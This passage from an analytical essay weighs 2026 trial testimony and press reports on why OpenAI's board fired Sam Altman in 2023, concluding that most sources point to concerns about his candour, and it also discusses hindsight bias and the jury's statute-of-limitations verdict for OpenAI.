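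In court, Sutskever called his support for Altman's return "a Hail Mary" and said he had thought the company "would be destroyed" without it. In the deposition he criticised the process as rushed and the board as inexperienced, and said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". For example, he had never checked Murati's claim to him that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out. But when Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of the safety review, he said no. His public regret in November 2023 was therefore mostly about the consequences of the firing, and is weak evidence against his reasons for wanting it.

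Molo also asked Sutskever why he had left OpenAI in 2024. Sutskever replied that he had "a big new vision" and thought a new company would suit it better. He described the purpose of Safe Superintelligence as "a new and different kind of research". His farewell message of May 2024 was similar, though OpenAI's exit terms might have explained its politeness. OpenAI had dropped those terms by the time he testified under oath. Sutskever, the only one of the 2024 departures who had voted to fire Altman, has therefore twice explained his departure without connecting it to safety at OpenAI. However, the public transcript omits pages 133 to 165 and 170 to 299, so he may have said more.

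### The New Yorker and the trial

The New Yorker's investigation appeared three weeks before the trial began. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the investigation's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". According to the magazine, some directors thought that Altman's job put the future of humanity in his hands and that the memos proved "he could not be trusted" with it. In this account, the directors cared about safety, but what they learned in 2023 was that Altman deceived people. This explanation fits the memo best. However, the wording is the reporters', and they were describing what directors had thought more than two years earlier.

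In a video shown to the jury in May, Toner gave much the same reasons as in her interview. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report that she traced the decision to Sutskever's approach to her and said there was "no one single cause". The directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" in Altman's honesty, his candour and his resistance to oversight. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes a fuller version of her answer, which adds concerns raised by two members of his inner management team and "his manipulation of board processes". None of the reasons she listed is a decision about AI safety. The alleged manipulation gives some support to the power reading, since it concerns who controlled the board.

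McCauley, also on video, spoke of "buckets of concerns". Piedmont Exedra reports that these were resistance to oversight, lies, and warnings from senior leaders about a "toxic culture" in which others were copying Altman's dishonesty. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She came closer than Toner to citing safety when she described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit could oversee the company just as "the stakes" were going to get a lot higher. The reporter added "for AI safety" in brackets after "stakes". She probably meant that, which would again make safety the reason oversight mattered.

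Murati's recorded testimony bears most directly on safety. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports her saying that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the internal board that reviews models before release. A lawyer asked if he had been telling the truth, and she said "no". This is almost certainly the episode in Sutskever's memo about GPT-4 Turbo, under a heading that accuses Altman of lying to Murati about the opinion of Jason Kwon, a senior executive. This evidence does not establish that the model went without a review, and Sutskever testified that he did not know whether it had. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, told the jury that no board could accept such conduct even if the model proved safe, but he was assuming that Musk's lawyers would prove their version. The evidence shows that Murati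 believed Altman had lied to her about a safety check, which could support both the view that the board fired him over candour and the view that it fired him over safety.

The rest of what she said was about his character. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a Reuters report, quotes her concern that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Yet she wanted him to stay as chief executive and was afraid that the company would fall apart. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification, although she had supplied most of the screenshots they were relying on. So someone could believe nearly everything in the memo and still not want him fired. The directors answered to a mission that came before the company, and their concern for safe AGI may partly explain why the same facts led them to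 a different decision. This is an inference from their job, since none of them has testified to it in those terms.

Rosie Campbell was the former safety employee who testified before the jury. She had worked on the AGI Readiness team, which OpenAI dissolved in 2024, and left at the end of that year because she saw no other role there where she could do the work she wanted. She testified that the company had become more focused on products over the years, and that she had worried after Altman's return because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones. Her testimony is good evidence of how safety staff saw the directors' defeat. But she had no part in the vote to fire Altman and, as reported, did not claim to know the reasons for it.

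Altman denied being dishonest, telling the court, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Molo suggested that people Altman had done business with had called him a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. His denial matters more for whether the directors were right than for why they fired him, because they could have acted on a mistaken belief that he lied.

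| Date | Item | What the source could know | Reading it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2020 | Amodei's notes | Altman's conduct at first hand, but not the vote | Candour, mixed with safety |
| 2023, before the vote | Sutskever's memo | His own reasons; many incidents only through Murati | Candour, with some power |
| 17 November 2023 | The board's statement | The directors' reasons | Candour |
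| May 2024 | Toner's interview | Her own reasons and the board's discussions | Candour |
| March 2025 | Hagey's excerpt | What insiders told her | Candour |
| May 2025 | Hao's book extract | What people around Sutskever told her | Candour and safety together, for Sutskever |
| October 2025 | Sutskever's deposition | His own reasons and the board's discussions | Candour for the motive, power for the timing; the Anthropic talks give some support to safety |
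| April 2026 | The New Yorker | Documents and interviews | Candour, with safety as what was at stake |
| May 2026 | Toner's and McCauley's testimony | Their own reasons | Candour, with some power |
| May 2026 | Sutskever's testimony | His own reasons | Candour, with safe AGI as one goal at risk |
| May 2026 | Murati's testimony | Altman's conduct, and what she gave Sutskever | Candour, with one episode about safety |
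| May 2026 | Campbell's testimony | The mood among safety staff | None; it concerns consequences |

### Whether hindsight or self-interest shaped the testimony

Every source below the board's statement in the table dates from after both the failure of the firing and the collapse of the Superalignment team. People who know an outcome tend to remember having expected it, and courts distrust statements of memory for related reasons. If the May 2024 reinterpretation of the firing had influenced the witnesses' memories, their accounts would probably have shifted towards safety as the reason for it.

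The directors' stated reasons have hardly changed. The main complaint in the memo, the statement of 17 November, Toner's interview and the testimony of three voters is about Altman's honesty. The remarks most likely to have been coloured by later events are McCauley's about the stakes and Sutskever's about safe AGI, and in both, safety is the background to a complaint about Altman. The public account did change. Fortune (2025) wrote that the firing was initially attributed to concerns about Altman's leadership and his communication with the board, "particularly regarding AI safety", though the board's statement had not given safety as a reason.

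The directors' consistency doesn't prove that their accounts are accurate, because people who have given a reason in public have an incentive to repeat it. Small details have also changed. In her interview, Toner said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, but under oath she said she first heard of it when an employee asked another director whether the board knew. Both could be true, and both support her point that the board was not told in advance. This incentive did not affect Sutskever's memo, because he wrote it in secret before anyone needed a public defence.

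Sutskever told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion the previous November, and he had testified in his deposition that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Calling the chief executive a habitual liar in a year when OpenAI might go public could only hurt Sutskever financially, which makes that part of his testimony more credible. But he also had a financial reason not to say that OpenAI was building AI dangerously, since that would worry investors more than an old quarrel among managers. If anything, then, his stake gave him a reason to understate any safety motive for the firing. He and Murati also each run a competitor to OpenAI.

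Toner and McCauley have reputations to defend. In late 2023, it helped them to deny that they were zealots who had nearly wrecked a company out of fear of AI. After the departures, a safety motive would have been more flattering, and they could have claimed one with little risk of contradiction. They did not, which modestly supports their account. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication before ChatGPT's release. She works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so her support for the view that the board fired Altman over his lack of candour counts for less.

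The lawyers chose the questions, which may matter more. Musk's side needed Altman to look dishonest. Eddy asked Sutskever about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder with personal ties to Anthropic's founders, apparently to suggest that the vote to fire Altman had served a rival. Neither side had much reason to ask in detail about the directors' fears of superintelligence, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had said that existential risk was outside the scope of the trial. The witnesses' near-silence on AI catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that they weren't thinking about it in 2023.

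### The verdict

On 18 May 2026 the jury found for OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft because Musk had sued too late. The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours, and Gonzalez Rogers adopted their advisory verdict. International Business Times' *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) explains that, because of the late filing, the court did not have to decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding commitments.

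International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives the cut-off dates for the three claims as August 2021, November 2021 and August 2022, the last of them fifteen months before the firing. The jurors had only to decide whether any harm to Musk came before those dates, so they could have reached the same verdict whether or not they believed what Toner, McCauley and Sutskever said. OpenAI therefore cannot fairly cite the verdict as a finding that Altman was honest with his board, and Musk's defeat is not evidence that the directors lacked good reasons for firing him.

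Musk called the outcome a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The appeal that reached that court over the summer came from a different case, in which his company xAI is trying to revive a claim that OpenAI stole trade secrets about data centres by hiring xAI staff. If Musk won a new trial of his own case, the jury would decide what OpenAI owed to its founders and donors, and the directors' reasons for firing Altman would come up again only as evidence about his character and how he ran the company.
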